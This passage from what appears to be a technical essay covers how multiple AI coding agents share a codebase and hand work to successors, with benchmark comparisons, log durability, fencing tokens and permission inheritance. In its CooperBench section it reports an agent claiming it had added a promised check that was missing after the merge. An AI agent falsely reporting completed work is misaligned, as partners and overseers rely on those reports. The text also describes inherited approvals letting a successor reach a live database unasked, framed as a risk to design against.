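| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig | PaperBench, Geng and Neubig | Commit0-Lite, Liu and colleagues | PaperBench, Liu and colleagues |
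|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Shared folder, instructions only | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.4 | – |
| Separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 72.7 |
| Shared folder, checked writes | – | – | 82.5 | 74.1 |

In Geng and Neubig's tests, worktrees did better than a shared folder with instructions. Liu and colleagues found little difference between the two on Commit0-Lite, but a large gain from their own system, STORM, which checks writes. With two other models, however, STORM scored lower on average on Commit0-Lite than one agent working alone (70.5 against 75.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 63.2 against 65.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro), and worktrees scored lower still. Each team also designed the system that did better in its own tests.

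Liu and colleagues attribute STORM's advantage to timing. A worktree hides a conflict until the merge, and by then both agents may have built a lot on incompatible assumptions. STORM reveals the conflict at the first write, while the agent still has its reasoning in context.

This delay could be worse after a takeover. In Geng and Neubig's system, the agent that wrote the conflicting change has to resolve the conflict. If that agent has stopped, its successor has to resolve it and may not know why the change was made. Merging early, while the inherited branch is still small, should make conflicts easier to resolve.

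STORM's version check would reject a late write from a predecessor if its files had changed in the meantime, but accept the write if nobody had touched them, so the check can't replace a fencing token. Neither study tested takeovers, since all the agents worked at the same time.

### Claims that a partner can't check

Agents in separate workspaces have to rely on what they tell one another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 652 programming tasks. Two agents started from the same code in separate containers, and each had to add a different feature. They could message each other but couldn't see each other's files. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but their reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks, so the agents had to coordinate.

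Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. On a smaller and apparently easier set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

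In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. The agent's partner had relied on the promise and had no way to verify it. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs and attributed 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments like this one. In another 42%, an agent knew its partner's plans but worked as if the partner weren't carrying them out. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

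A successor is usually better placed than these agents, because it can open its predecessor's branch and see whether the check is there. It loses that advantage if it gets only the notes, or if the predecessor never committed the change. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact function definition into their messages or agree on precisely where new code will go. A predecessor could likewise put the commit and line numbers beside each claim in its notes.

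### A log that survives the crash

Carlini's agents lose their conversation when a session ends, so he told them to update their progress files often. Anthropic's hosted service avoids this loss by keeping the session log outside the process that may crash.

The successor can retrieve the events just before a particular action without loading the whole log, for example to see what information the predecessor had when it started the conversion script. The log stays available, so clearing the model's context doesn't lose the evidence.

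When a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can ask for a new container built from a standard recipe. Edits that existed only in the old container would presumably be lost, even though the log still records them. A successor should therefore check that the files match the log before it continues.

An outside log also can't show that the old harness has stopped. If the old harness was only slow, it could resume the session while the new one is running it. The log service could prevent this by giving each new harness a higher fencing token and rejecting events from the old one, but the tools that change files and databases would have to check the token too.

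### Whose permissions apply

A lease shows that the successor is the only agent allowed to work on the task, but not what the user has authorized it to do. The software may still pass on the predecessor's permissions. When a user approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses "don't ask again", the approval generally applies in every worktree of the repository, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. If the user in the order service had approved the command that runs the conversion script this way, a successor in a new worktree could run it without asking, even if someone had since pointed the script at the live database.

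Passwords can pass to a successor in the same way. In Anthropic's early design, they were in the same container as the code the agent wrote, so any agent that took over the container could have read them. Anthropic now keeps them outside the container. When the agent calls an external service, a separate program identifies the session, fetches the password and makes the call. The successor never sees the password, but if it resumes the same session, it can probably still reach the same services. Someone therefore has to decide at the handoff whether that access should continue.

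Nikolaev's system makes each agent declare the changes it needs. Permission to edit a file doesn't include permission to delete or rename it. A team could apply this to takeovers by ending the predecessor's approvals when its lease expires and having the successor request its own. In the order service, the successor would need permission to edit the project and write to the staging database. It wouldn't need access to the live database, so if the predecessor had that access, the handoff is a good time to remove it.
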